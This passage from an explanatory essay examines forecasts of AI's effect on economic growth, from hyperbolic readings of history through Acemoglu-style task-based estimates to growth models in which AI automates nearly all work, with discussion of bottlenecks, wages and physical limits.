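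The early data are also poor. Most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, so economists estimate ancient output mainly from population. Roodman's first figure, for 10,000 BCE, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each. That population is itself an estimate, and his next data point comes 5,000 years later. A model that closely fits these numbers is partly fitting historians' assumptions.

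In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel questions whether growth followed a smooth curve. He examines the "hyperbolic" reading of history, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (B equals 1). He doubts that the unreliable figures from before the Industrial Revolution can establish this pattern, and he considers separate changes in growth a serious alternative. Roodman replies in the comments on the paper that B need not equal 1, because any value above zero still gives accelerating growth and a singularity. This is correct, but it does not settle whether growth rose steadily or in jumps. Roodman's own test is evidence of jumps in at least part of the record. When he fits the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories, and the model also underestimates growth up to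 1870 and 1913.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky points out that modern growth is far faster than anything before it, whether the growth rate has risen steadily with output or changed in jumps. Which of these is right still matters for forecasting. If the growth rate rises steadily with output, another acceleration is due soon. If it changes in jumps, another jump is possible, but its date would depend on its cause, which we can't identify by fitting a curve to past output.

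Recent growth is the clearest evidence against the smooth curve. Without random shocks, Roodman's equation can reach infinity in 2047 only if the world economy doubles between 2019 and about 2028. At 3% a year, it would grow by only about 30% in those nine years. Even reaching infinity in 2063, the late end of his range, would require a doubling by about 2033. Roodman acknowledges that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than his model predicts. Hanson's preferred version also predicts faster growth than has occurred. It puts the halfway point of the shift to industry in 2020 and implies growth of 5 to 6% a year around then, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000, growing 3.7% a year.

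An older forecast has failed more obviously. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to population and projected an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Hanson's approach has had one success. When he fitted the four-curve version to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. However, his preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, and he chose both equations knowing how the century had turned out.

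The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in modern economic data. In his growth model, whether one occurs depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour and materials. If the price of computing falls by 90% and the elasticity is 2, spending on computing rises tenfold relative to spending on other inputs. If the elasticity is 0.5, relative spending falls by about two-thirds, because firms still need the other inputs and spend their savings on them. A singularity driven by computing therefore requires the share of spending that goes to information to keep rising as information gets cheaper. Nordhaus ran several tests of this kind and concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI, so they are good evidence that ordinary computers were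 not about to cause explosive growth, but weaker evidence about systems that can do much of people's work.

### What each comparison implies

Suppose the world economy would grow by 3% a year without advanced AI. The table applies each comparison to the following ten years. It ignores adoption lags and uses the slowest of Hanson's possible new eras.

| Comparison | Annual growth | Output after ten years, relative to no AI |
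|---|---|---|
| Digital technology | 3.8% | 8% larger |
| Electricity | 4.3% | 13% larger |
| Roodman's curve, 2026–2036 | About 9%, rising to 18% | 2.4 times as large |
| Hanson's next era, doubling every four years | 19% | 4.2 times as large |

The row for Roodman's curve is already wrong for 2026, when world growth is far below 9%. A forecaster could reject that curve and distrust Hanson's equations without ruling out the last row. There, Davidson argues that because growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, people should give some probability to its doing so again.

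Even a small chance that AI starts a new era of growth raises the expected gain in output substantially. If there is a 95% chance that AI resembles digital technology and a 5% chance of a new era in which the economy doubles every four years for the whole decade, the expected gain is about 24%, compared with 8% from digital technology alone. Two-thirds of the 24% comes from the 5% chance. Replacing digital technology with electricity as the ordinary case adds five percentage points, while raising the chance of a new era from 5% to 10% adds about 16 percentage points.

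## Estimating the next decade task by task

To estimate AI's effect over the next ten years, most economists start from the work people do today rather than from comparisons with electricity or farming, which do not depend on what AI can do. They list the tasks in the economy, estimate how much AI will save on each, and add up the savings. Their estimates range from less than 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, although most of these economists use nearly the same formula.

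### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one part of the economy becomes slightly more productive, total productivity rises by that gain multiplied by the part's share of output. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of output and its cost falls by 10%, TFP rises by 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%. For many tasks at once, one adds up the products:

TFP gain = sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × productivity gain on that task)

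Cheaper bookkeeping would also lead some firms to buy more of it and some bookkeepers to change jobs, but economists can ignore these shifts as long as the gain is small. In a competitive economy, firms already employ people where they are worth most, so moving a few of them between tasks barely changes output. As Acemoglu points out, the calculation is also the same whether AI does a task alone or helps a person do it faster.

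By this formula, even a very effective tool adds little to TFP if it is used only in a small occupation. Shenk estimates in AI Frontiers that copywriters make up about 0.17% of the US workforce. If they produce a similar share of output, a tool that halved the cost of their work would raise TFP by less than 0.1%.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu needs the share of output that AI will affect within ten years and the average saving on it. He splits each of these in two:

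ten-year TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour saving per task × labour's share of costs

A task is "exposed" if AI could do a large part of it. Acemoglu takes his exposure figures from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. GPT-4 judged how much of each task a language model could do, including with software that developers might later build around it. Acemoglu drops every task with a score of 50% or less, weights the occupations by their total wages, and finds that 20% of US work is exposed.

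Firms will not automate a task if the system costs more than it saves. To account for this, Acemoglu uses Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who compared costs and benefits for computer vision (software that interprets images) and found automation worthwhile for 23% of exposed tasks. He had no such figure for other kinds of AI, so he applies this one to all exposed tasks and gets 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks.

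The labour saving of 27% is the average from two studies. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), professionals with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) found a productivity gain of about 14% among customer-service staff who received an AI assistant. Acemoglu leaves out an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2023), in which programmers worked 56% faster, because the coding task suited the tool unusually well.

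Firms also pay for buildings and equipment, so a 27% saving on labour is a smaller saving on total cost. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the industries that do the exposed work, which brings the saving down to 14.4%. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a 0.66% increase in TFP after ten years, or a little over 0.06 pp a year.

The better-known figure of 0.71% comes from the working paper. Aghion and Bunel, who used that version, record a labour share of 57%, and 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 gives 0.71%. The lower labour share in the published article therefore explains the whole difference between the two figures.

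Acemoglu gets from TFP to GDP by adding the investment that higher productivity attracts. If the capital stock grows in proportion, the GDP gain is 1.75 times the TFP gain, or 1.16%. With a large investment boom, it could reach 1.56%. He regards TFP as the better guide to welfare because the extra investment requires people to consume less.

He also tests his estimate by changing one input at a time. Including the programming experiment raises the TFP gain to 0.89%. If the cost of computer vision falls by 10% a year, firms find it worthwhile to automate 30% of exposed tasks, and the gain is about 0.9%. Because the inputs multiply, both changes together would raise the gain to 0.06 × 0.193 = 1.16%, so testing them separately understates the uncertainty in the estimate.

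### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is too high, because the experiments covered work that AI learns easily. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and result, as in transcribing a recording or keeping service records. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a patient or hiring someone, depend on context, and people may never find out whether they chose well. AI has to learn these tasks mostly by imitating people, so it may do no better than the average person.

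His research assistant, Can Yeşildere, labelled 500 exposed tasks by hand as easy or hard, and a statistical model then learned from these labels to sort all 4,089. By total wages, about 73% of the exposed work came out as easy. Nobody has measured the savings on the hard tasks, so Acemoglu supposes 7%, half of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in customer service. That is a saving of 3.7% on total cost. The sum is then:

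(3.3% of GDP × 14.4%) + (1.3% of GDP × 3.7%) = about 0.53% in ten years

Small rounding differences aside, this matches the published article, and Cunningham quotes the same 0.53% from the working paper.

Shenk presents Acemoglu and Korinek as disagreeing mainly about hard tasks. Korinek thinks tasks vary continuously in difficulty and that AI will gradually become able to do harder ones. This disagreement matters for the long run, but separating hard tasks from easy ones hardly changes Acemoglu's ten-year estimate. If AI saved as much on the hard tasks as on the easy ones, the estimated gain would rise by only 0.13 percentage points, back to 0.66%. His estimate is small mainly because he expects AI to affect less than 5% of all work.

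### How other inputs raise the estimate

Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula and get 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his result. The table starts from his working paper and introduces their changes one after another.

| Change | Ten-year TFP gain |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs: 20% × 23% × 27% × 57% | 0.71% |
| Exposed share rises from 20% to 60% | 2.1% |
| Share worth automating rises from 23% to 50% | 4.6% |
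| Labour saving rises from 27% to 40% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel take their exposure figure from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who assess the abilities a job requires instead of its separate tasks. Such a broad measure probably includes a lot of work that AI helps with only a little, so it should be combined with a smaller average saving, but Aghion and Bunel use a larger one.

Their objection to the 23% is stronger. The figure comes from computer vision alone, and they read it as the share of tasks worth automating at current costs, but Acemoglu describes it as the share for the next ten years. If they are right, his estimate leaves out any fall in the price of AI over the decade. In Svanberg and colleagues' scenarios, the share reaches about 50% in ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if they halve every year. Acemoglu replies that firms also pay for data and programming,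 so the cost of automating a task falls more slowly than the cost of computing.

Aghion and Bunel average all three studies to estimate the labour saving. For customer service, they use the 25% gain that workers reached after a few months with the assistant, instead of 14%. When every input varies between the lowest and highest values they consider plausible, the formula gives 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

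Arnon's projection for the Penn Wharton Budget Model keeps the 23% but doubles the exposed share to 40%. Arnon uses the same ratings as Acemoglu and attributes the difference to how each of them interprets the scale. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A score of 0.5 means that AI could do between 50 and 90% of the task. Acemoglu took it to mean exactly 50% (he describes the scores as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), so he dropped that group and kept only tasks of which AI could do at least 90%. With 40% exposed and his other published inputs unchanged, Acemoglu's ten-year gain would double to about 1.3%.

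Arnon's exposed share ranges from 76% of the work in office support to under 3% in cleaning and grounds maintenance. He estimates that AI will affect just under 10% of GDP at first and about 15% after two decades, and assumes the labour saving will grow from 25 to 40%. With Acemoglu's labour share of 0.535, the long-run gain is 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.535, or 3.2%. Arnon's figure for 2075 is 3.7%, which also includes a small gain from the growth of sectors where productivity rises faster. His figure for 2035 is only 1.5% because he assumes that businesses will take up AI about as quickly as they took up the personal computer and the internet, with 40 to 50% of workers using it by the end of the first decade.

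Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the OECD, estimated a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 pp a year for the United States in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024). They assume a saving of 30% per task, only slightly above Acemoglu's. With that saving and a labour share of 57%, AI would have to affect 15 to 35% of output, instead of 4.6%, for his formula to give their result. A slightly smaller share would be enough in the OECD model because it also links industries. When AI makes software cheaper, banks that buy it have lower costs too. The economists then reduce their estimate to account for the growing weight of sectors that AI barely improves. The blogger himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か?*, quotes the abstract of a later version, in which the range has risen to 0.3 to 0.9 pp.

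The speed of adoption is also a central assumption in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025). Its range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points for labour productivity in the most exposed countries covers slow, medium and fast adoption.

Goldman Sachs's economists used a different procedure, which Cunningham summarises. They judged which kinds of work activity AI could do across more than 900 occupations. They assumed AI would usually replace a worker if it could do at least half of the job, and would help the worker if it could do between 10 and 49%. By this rule, AI replaces 7% of US workers, helps 63% and leaves 30% unaffected. They estimated that labour productivity would rise by 15% over about ten years, or roughly 1.5 percentage points a year.

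Acemoglu's formula can also produce Goldman Sachs's 15%. If 60% of tasks are exposed, all of them are worth automating, and labour savings (27%) and the labour share (53.5%) stay at Acemoglu's values, TFP rises by 0.60 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 8.7%. Multiplying by 1.75 to allow for investment gives 15%. Goldman Sachs could therefore have reached its figure by counting much more work as affected and describing a decade of widespread AI adoption by businesses, without assuming unusually large savings on each task. Its estimate implies TFP growth of roughly 0.9 pp a year, not far above Aghion and Bunel's.

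Several of these forecasts also share their inputs. IMF economists started from Acemoglu's figures for exposure, profitability and labour savings in their forecast for Europe. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, assumed a gain of 1.5 pp a year, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily and colleagues. It calculated that GDP would be almost 30% higher after ten years. Such forecasts can show what follows from an input, but their agreement is not independent evidence that the input is right.

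### Estimates from observed use

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken a person about 90 minutes without AI, and using Claude cut the time by about 80%. Extended to the whole economy, these savings would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade, roughly doubling its recent rate. Anthropic does not present this as a prediction.

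*AI Economics* (2026) compares the inputs from Anthropic's January 2026 update with Acemoglu's. The two cover almost the same part of the economy, about 18 to 20% of all wages.

| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks count | Those GPT-4 could do in principle | Those people use Claude for |
| Share of wages | About 18–19% | About 18–20% |
| Speed on each task | 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast | 9 to 12 times as fast |
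| Share worth automating | 23% | No separate test |

These differences are large enough to explain the gap. If AI makes people ten times faster, it saves 90% of their time. Across tasks that account for 19% of all wages, that would free about 17% of the economy's labour and raise output per hour by about 20% over ten years, or close to 1.8% a year. If only 23% of those tasks were worth automating, the gain would fall to about 0.4% a year. If all of them were worth automating but AI saved only 27% of the time spent on each, the gain would be about 0.5% a year.

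Anthropic leaves out the profitability test because people who already use Claude for a task have presumably decided that it is worth the cost. This assumption is reasonable for those users but weaker for others who do the same kind of work, since the first people to use AI for a task are likely to be those for whom it works best. The time savings are also uncertain, because Claude estimated them itself and conversation records don't show how long users later spent checking the answers.

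Anthropic has since allowed for some of these problems. The Decoder reports that Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks under one hour and 45% of those over five hours when other software sent it the tasks. In chat conversations, where people can correct Claude, Anthropic estimates that the success rate would stay above 50% for tasks of up to about 19 hours. Adjusting for failures, and for steps that become bottlenecks when AI speeds up the rest of a job, lowers the estimate from 1.8 to between 0.7 and 1.2 pp a year. Dividing by 1.75 gives roughly 0.4 to 0.7 pp of TFP, about six to ten times Acemoglu's figure.

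### Large gains and moving technology

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes, but the newer estimates involve much larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) bases its gains on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. It extrapolates the progress of AI models to get an average productivity boost of 175% per task over the coming decade. Multiplying 19.9% by 175% and by 57% gives a total gain of about 20% in ten years.

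This calculation doesn't exclude tasks where using AI would be unprofitable. Applying Acemoglu's 23% for the profitable share would lower the result from 20% to 4.6%. The calculation also uses the increase in output per hour where Acemoglu uses the cost saving. The two are nearly equal when gains are small, since a worker who produces 10% more per hour needs 9% less time for each item. But a worker who produces 175% more needs only 64% less time, and using 64% in the formula instead of 175% would give a total gain of 7% instead of 20%.

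The TFP gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Labour in exposed tasks is about 11% of all costs here. If it becomes 2.75 times as productive and the elasticity is 2, people buy a lot more of the cheaper work, and TFP rises by the full 20%. The gain is 12% with an elasticity of 1, and about 10% with 0.5, the value Acemoglu uses for tasks. The simple formula can't show this range because it leaves out the elasticity.

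The method holds both the task ratings and the savings fixed, and most of the calculations use a single saving that never changes. The writers used ChatGPT-3.5, and the programmers used a tool built on GPT-3.

Economists Jones and Tonetti question whether a single saving can describe automation. A firm that follows costs closely switches from workers to machines when both cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The firm gains afterwards because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this difference has historically been at least 3 percentage points a year in US industries. If AI took over Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks and improved at that relative pace, it would add 0.046 × 3 = 0.14 percentage points to growth every year, as long as those tasks kept their share of spending. That is twice his annual estimate, and the gains could continue beyond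 ten years.

### New products and research

The formula covers only work that already exists. It leaves out products that nobody can make today and AI that speeds up scientific discovery. Aghion and Bunel think AI in research, unlike the automation of ordinary work, could raise growth permanently. They compare it to calculus, which opened up whole areas of physics. They also see a practical limit, since AI can propose millions of new materials but someone still has to test them in a laboratory.

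Acemoglu deliberately left out changes in science because he does not expect large ones to reach the economy within ten years. He also left out new products and tasks, partly because they are hard to measure, but mainly because he thinks technology companies care more about automation and making money from personal data. He would like these companies to build tools that give electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information for difficult problems, and he believes the gains could be much larger if they did. He doubts this will happen without new policies and institutions.

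Acemoglu also puts a number on new products that raise GDP while making people worse off. He uses a study of students who would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but would also pay $19 to have everyone in their network leave. On that basis, AI-driven manipulation and cyberattacks that added 2% to GDP would lower welfare by about 0.72%. He calls the calculation speculative, and it rests on college students' feelings about two apps. (One line of the published article has 0.072%, but 0.02 × 0.36 is 0.72%.)

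His point about time is stronger than his point about companies' priorities. A discovery made with AI in 2030 may need years of testing and investment before it affects GDP, so leaving out research does limited damage to a forecast for 2034 but would do far more to one for 2060. New products can arrive sooner, however. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites evidence that firms investing in AI have grown mainly through product innovation, which the formula leaves out.

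Acemoglu also has reasons to think his estimate is too high. Few businesses had invested in AI when he wrote, and small firms do much of the exposed work. Reorganisation takes time, and by one estimate he cites, digital technology took at least 20 years to yield returns. His formula leaves out these factors, so he treats 0.66% as an upper bound. But he has also said, in a remark Cunningham quotes, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years."

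### Inputs that newer evidence has overtaken

The exposed share of 20% now looks too low. Arnon gets 40% from the same ratings, and people already use one company's models for tasks that make up nearly 20% of wages. Not all of those are tasks that most workers give to AI, but it is hard to treat 20% as the limit of what AI could do by 2034.

The 23% figure for profitable tasks is the least supported input. It never applied to language models, and it makes little allowance for AI getting cheaper. Nobody has measured a replacement, so Aghion and Bunel's 50% is more a guess about which way the figure should move than an estimate.

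A labour saving of 27% still fits the controlled studies, since the seven on Arnon's list average about 25%. Those studies mostly tested tools from 2023 or earlier, and newer usage data suggest far larger savings on the tasks people choose to give to AI. But large savings on individual tasks may not spread to the rest of the economy. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* also cites Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), who found only small effects of chatbots on earnings and hours in Danish records. It notes that gains can turn negative on tasks beyond AI's abilities, and that researchers have rarely measured how gains change as AI moves to harder tasks and other firms. Any estimate of the average saving across all exposed work is therefore still largely a guess. The choice of labour share matters least, since 53.5% and 57% give almost the same answer.

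With Arnon's 40% for exposure, Aghion and Bunel's 50% and 40%, and the published labour share, the formula gives 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.535 = 4.3% over ten years. That is about 0.4 percentage points a year, more than six times Acemoglu's estimate but still less than electricity seems to have added.

Even extreme inputs do not lead to explosive growth. Suppose AI did all of the exposed 40% of work and the labour in it cost nothing. With an elasticity of 0.5, TFP would be about 62% higher. Spread over ten years, that is 5% a year, after which the gains would stop. Growth of 30% a year would require AI to do far more of the economy's work, or to keep making new discoveries that raise productivity further.

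## Modelling an economy in which AI can do nearly all work

Counting tasks works best when AI changes only a small part of the economy. Growth theorists instead assume that machines can do all or nearly all of the work people do now, and use standard equations to work out what happens to output. In most of their models growth speeds up, and in many it passes 30% a year. How much weight these results deserve depends largely on whether a few tasks that machines do slowly, or not at all, would hold back the rest of the economy.

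### Workers that firms can buy

A production function is an equation that links output to what goes into it. The usual one is:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is capital's share of income, here 0.4. If K and L both double, output doubles, because firms can build and staff a second copy of every factory. If only K doubles, output rises by just 32% (2^0.4 = 1.32), because twice as many machines share the same workers. A society can use part of its output to add machines, but it can't turn output into adult workers. Investment alone therefore brings smaller and smaller gains, and long-run growth has to come from population and technology.

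If AI systems, with robots where necessary, can do any job, firms can buy workers in the same way as they buy machines. Investment can then double both K and L, which doubles output, so the gains from investment no longer shrink. Growth settles at a rate that depends on the share of output the economy saves and the cost of a digital worker.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) hold technology fixed, assume that labour receives 70% of income, and find that growth exceeds 30% a year if a digital worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. With a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that the actual cost is also about $15,000, based on chip prices at the time and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second.

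The agreement between the two figures is fragile. In this model, a tenfold rise in the cost of a worker cuts growth to a fifth, so if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, also a plausible estimate, growth is about 6% instead of 30%. The $15,000 also pays for only one year of computing, but the equations treat it as the price of a worker who keeps working. If a chip lasts three years, the worker costs about $45,000 and growth is roughly 14%, not counting the cost of robots or of replacing worn-out chips. However, Erdil and Besiroglu cite evidence that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, which would offset a threefold increase in cost in four years.

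Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss whether demand could keep up with output. Doubling the number of AI workers, unlike doubling the population, adds output without adding people to consume it, so without new inventions the existing people would have to want ever more of the same goods. They reply that raising everyone to the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply GDP many times and needs no new technology. That is true, but growth would still reach a limit unless research supplied new things to buy.

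### Machines that also do research

Ideas differ from machines because any number of factories can use the same design at once. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, output doubles with existing technology, and whatever the additional researchers discover comes on top. Growth theorists describe discovery with a second equation:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^φ

R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Because A^φ keeps rising, research effort has to keep growing to keep technology growing at a steady rate. Each 1% of growth in effort sustains λ/φ per cent of growth in technology. For the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for λ/φ from Bloom and colleagues (2020).

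If AI can do research, the economy can buy research effort too. The outcome then depends on λ/φ + β, where β is the percentage by which output rises, with technology held fixed, when every input that investment can increase grows by 1%.

| What investment can multiply | Sum | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and buildings, plus research spending | 0.32 + 0.4 = 0.72 | Steady, at a pace that population growth sets in the long run |
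| Machines, buildings and AI workers, with no new ideas | 0 + 1 = 1 | Steady but faster, depending on saving and the cost of an AI worker |
| Machines, buildings, AI workers and AI researchers | 0.32 + 1 = 1.32 | Accelerating |

In the last row, if all inputs grow by 10%, output eventually grows by about 13%, which allows a larger increase in inputs in the next round. The growth rate then keeps rising and at some point passes 30%, unless something outside the equations stops it, but the sum alone doesn't show how soon. The sum stays above 1 for any β greater than 0.68, so growth would accelerate even if a shortage of land or materials made the returns to investment diminish considerably.

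Taken literally, the accelerating case ends in infinite output, as Roodman's curve does. Davidson does not think this discredits the models, because every model stops applying at some point and these could still be informative long before then.

Davidson also uses them to explain the history of growth. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer instead of increasing their number, and growth per person in the leading economies has stayed near 2% a year ever since. With AI workers, more output would again lead to more workers and more ideas. Davidson's evidence includes a comparison by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions that had been cut off from each other for about 10,000 years: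 Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matches their ranking by original population. The chance of such a match arising by luck is 1 in 120, although the larger regions may also have had better crops and animals.

The same theory implies that growth will slow without AI. The United Nations expects population growth to fall during this century, so the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too. Davidson therefore finds both stagnation and explosive growth plausible by 2100, and finds it harder to justify another eighty years at a steady 2%. If he is right, AI could matter a great deal without raising growth above 2%, as perhaps electricity did.

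### Tasks that stay slow

A string quartet still takes four players half an hour to perform, as it did two centuries ago. Players' pay has risen anyway, because otherwise they would have taken other jobs, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. This pattern is known as Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who described it. When productivity rises quickly in a sector, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of spending, so more and more of the economy consists of work that is hard to speed up.

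How badly slow tasks hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If all tasks matter equally, output is:

Y = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here x is the amount done of each task. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so output is 1 divided by the average of 1/x across all tasks. If x is 1 for every task, output is 1. If productivity then becomes infinite in half of all tasks, 1/x falls to zero for those tasks, the average falls to 0.5, and output rises only to 2. With infinite productivity in 90% of tasks, the average is 0.1 and output is 10. Similarly, infinite productivity in software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of its GDP.

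These results assume that everyone stays in their old job. If everyone whose tasks disappear moves to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets twice as many workers in the first case and ten times as many in the second, so output rises to 4 or 100. Erdil and Besiroglu use this more favourable version. The last column of the table shows that gain spread evenly over twenty years.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move | Annual growth over 20 years if workers move |
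|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 26% |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 58% |

So a brake this strong still permits very fast growth for a while, provided AI takes over nearly everything within a couple of decades. With a stronger brake, where the elasticity is a third and a quarter of all tasks stay with people, output rises only eightfold even when workers move. Erdil and Besiroglu think both values are too pessimistic. They point to elasticity estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States, but these measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, and substitution between individual tasks could be harder.

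Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this kind of model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* to reconcile decades of automation with steady growth. The economist Matt Clancy explains their reasoning in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu. Suppose that inventing new technology requires completing every task on a long list. Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, which frees 1% of the researchers to help with the rest. But ideas also get harder to find, so each task takes 1% more hours each year. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2%. Growth can explode only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

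Predicted growth depends heavily on whether "1% of tasks" means 1% of the *remaining* tasks or 1% of the *original* list. Under the table's formula with workers who move, if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by 2% every year, and after a century people still do 37% of the original list. If machines instead take over 1% of the original list each year, output grows by 2% in the first year, about 4% a year at the halfway point, 23% in the year when the share left to people falls from 10% to 9%, and 56% when it falls from 5% to 4%. The two paths look almost the same at the start. A century of steady growth fits the slower path better, but Besiroglu argues that past automation needed engineers to redesign one process after another, while AI could take over many tasks at once as developers buy more computing power. Clancy replies that the computing power used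 to train AI had already grown 100-million-fold in a decade without any visible effect on economic growth.

### Measuring the weak links

Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much they have mattered. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. By this estimate, growth has come mostly from giving machines new tasks, because better machines for the same tasks soon stop helping. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks businesses automated in each period, a step they themselves call "heroic".

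The model's projections allow research itself to be automated. Automation leads to ideas that lead to more automation, so growth speeds up in both scenarios. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of the private business sector since 1950, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. Both scenarios use the same equations and differ only in which part of the past AI is assumed to resemble, and past data can't show which assumption is right.

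These numbers come from a preliminary draft. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) quotes an earlier draft, in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion is perhaps visible after 2100. He thinks weak links explain much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts the general approach but believes automation will come sooner, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions another new model, in which growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. So accepting weak links does not by itself rule out explosive growth, even this century, because the timing depends on how quickly machines can take over the last tasks.

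Jones expects AI to have modest effects for the next decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), although he thinks it will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that weak links may bring AI's dangers forward while delaying its benefits. Production requires every link to hold, but an attacker who uses AI to break into the financial system has to damage only one.

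### Wages

The last tasks to be automated matter even more for wages than for output. As long as only people can do some necessary work, that work becomes more valuable as other work gets cheaper, and the people who do it can earn more. Once machines can do that work too, no firm has a reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost.

Korinek and Suh's scenario shows the second situation. Wages fall by 85%, which would cut a salary of $100,000 to $15,000, the same as Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the cost of a year of computing for a digital worker. Growth in the scenario is 18%. Full automation need not bring growth of 30%, because the rate still depends on saving, costs and technical progress. An economy in which AI does 95% of all work could have much the same output as one that is about to reach 100%, but its workers could earn several times as much.

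### Objections to the models

The models handle the objection that ideas are getting harder to find better than any other, because λ/φ already measures that difficulty. If the ratio were 0.1 instead of 0.32, growth would still accelerate as long as β exceeded 0.9. Davidson also considered whether harder research, rather than falling birth rates, ended the earlier acceleration. In the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had continued to rise with output, even with the actual decline in research returns. Nobody can check whether a ratio estimated from human researchers would hold for a thousand times as much research effort.

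Physical inputs are a more serious concern. Clancy suggests that rare earth metals or other materials could run short. Besiroglu would want evidence that such a resource is vital, has no substitute even with much better technology, and can't be produced in ten times the present quantity. He and Erdil examine land and energy. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use, and towns and roads cover only about 1.5 million of 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land and energy use rose in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would cover all habitable land after 16 years and use all the sunlight after about 27. These limits would therefore allow one or two decades of explosive growth, but they could cap the total change by 2100 unless production becomes more efficient.

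Building things quickly may be the harder part. China has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by around 15% at its fastest, partly by copying existing technology from elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu think an economy with AI to help could double that peak rate. They first use the history of growth to estimate a 40% chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth rises tenfold. They then lower that estimate, mainly because current estimates of the returns to capital and labour are well above the 0.68 that acceleration requires.

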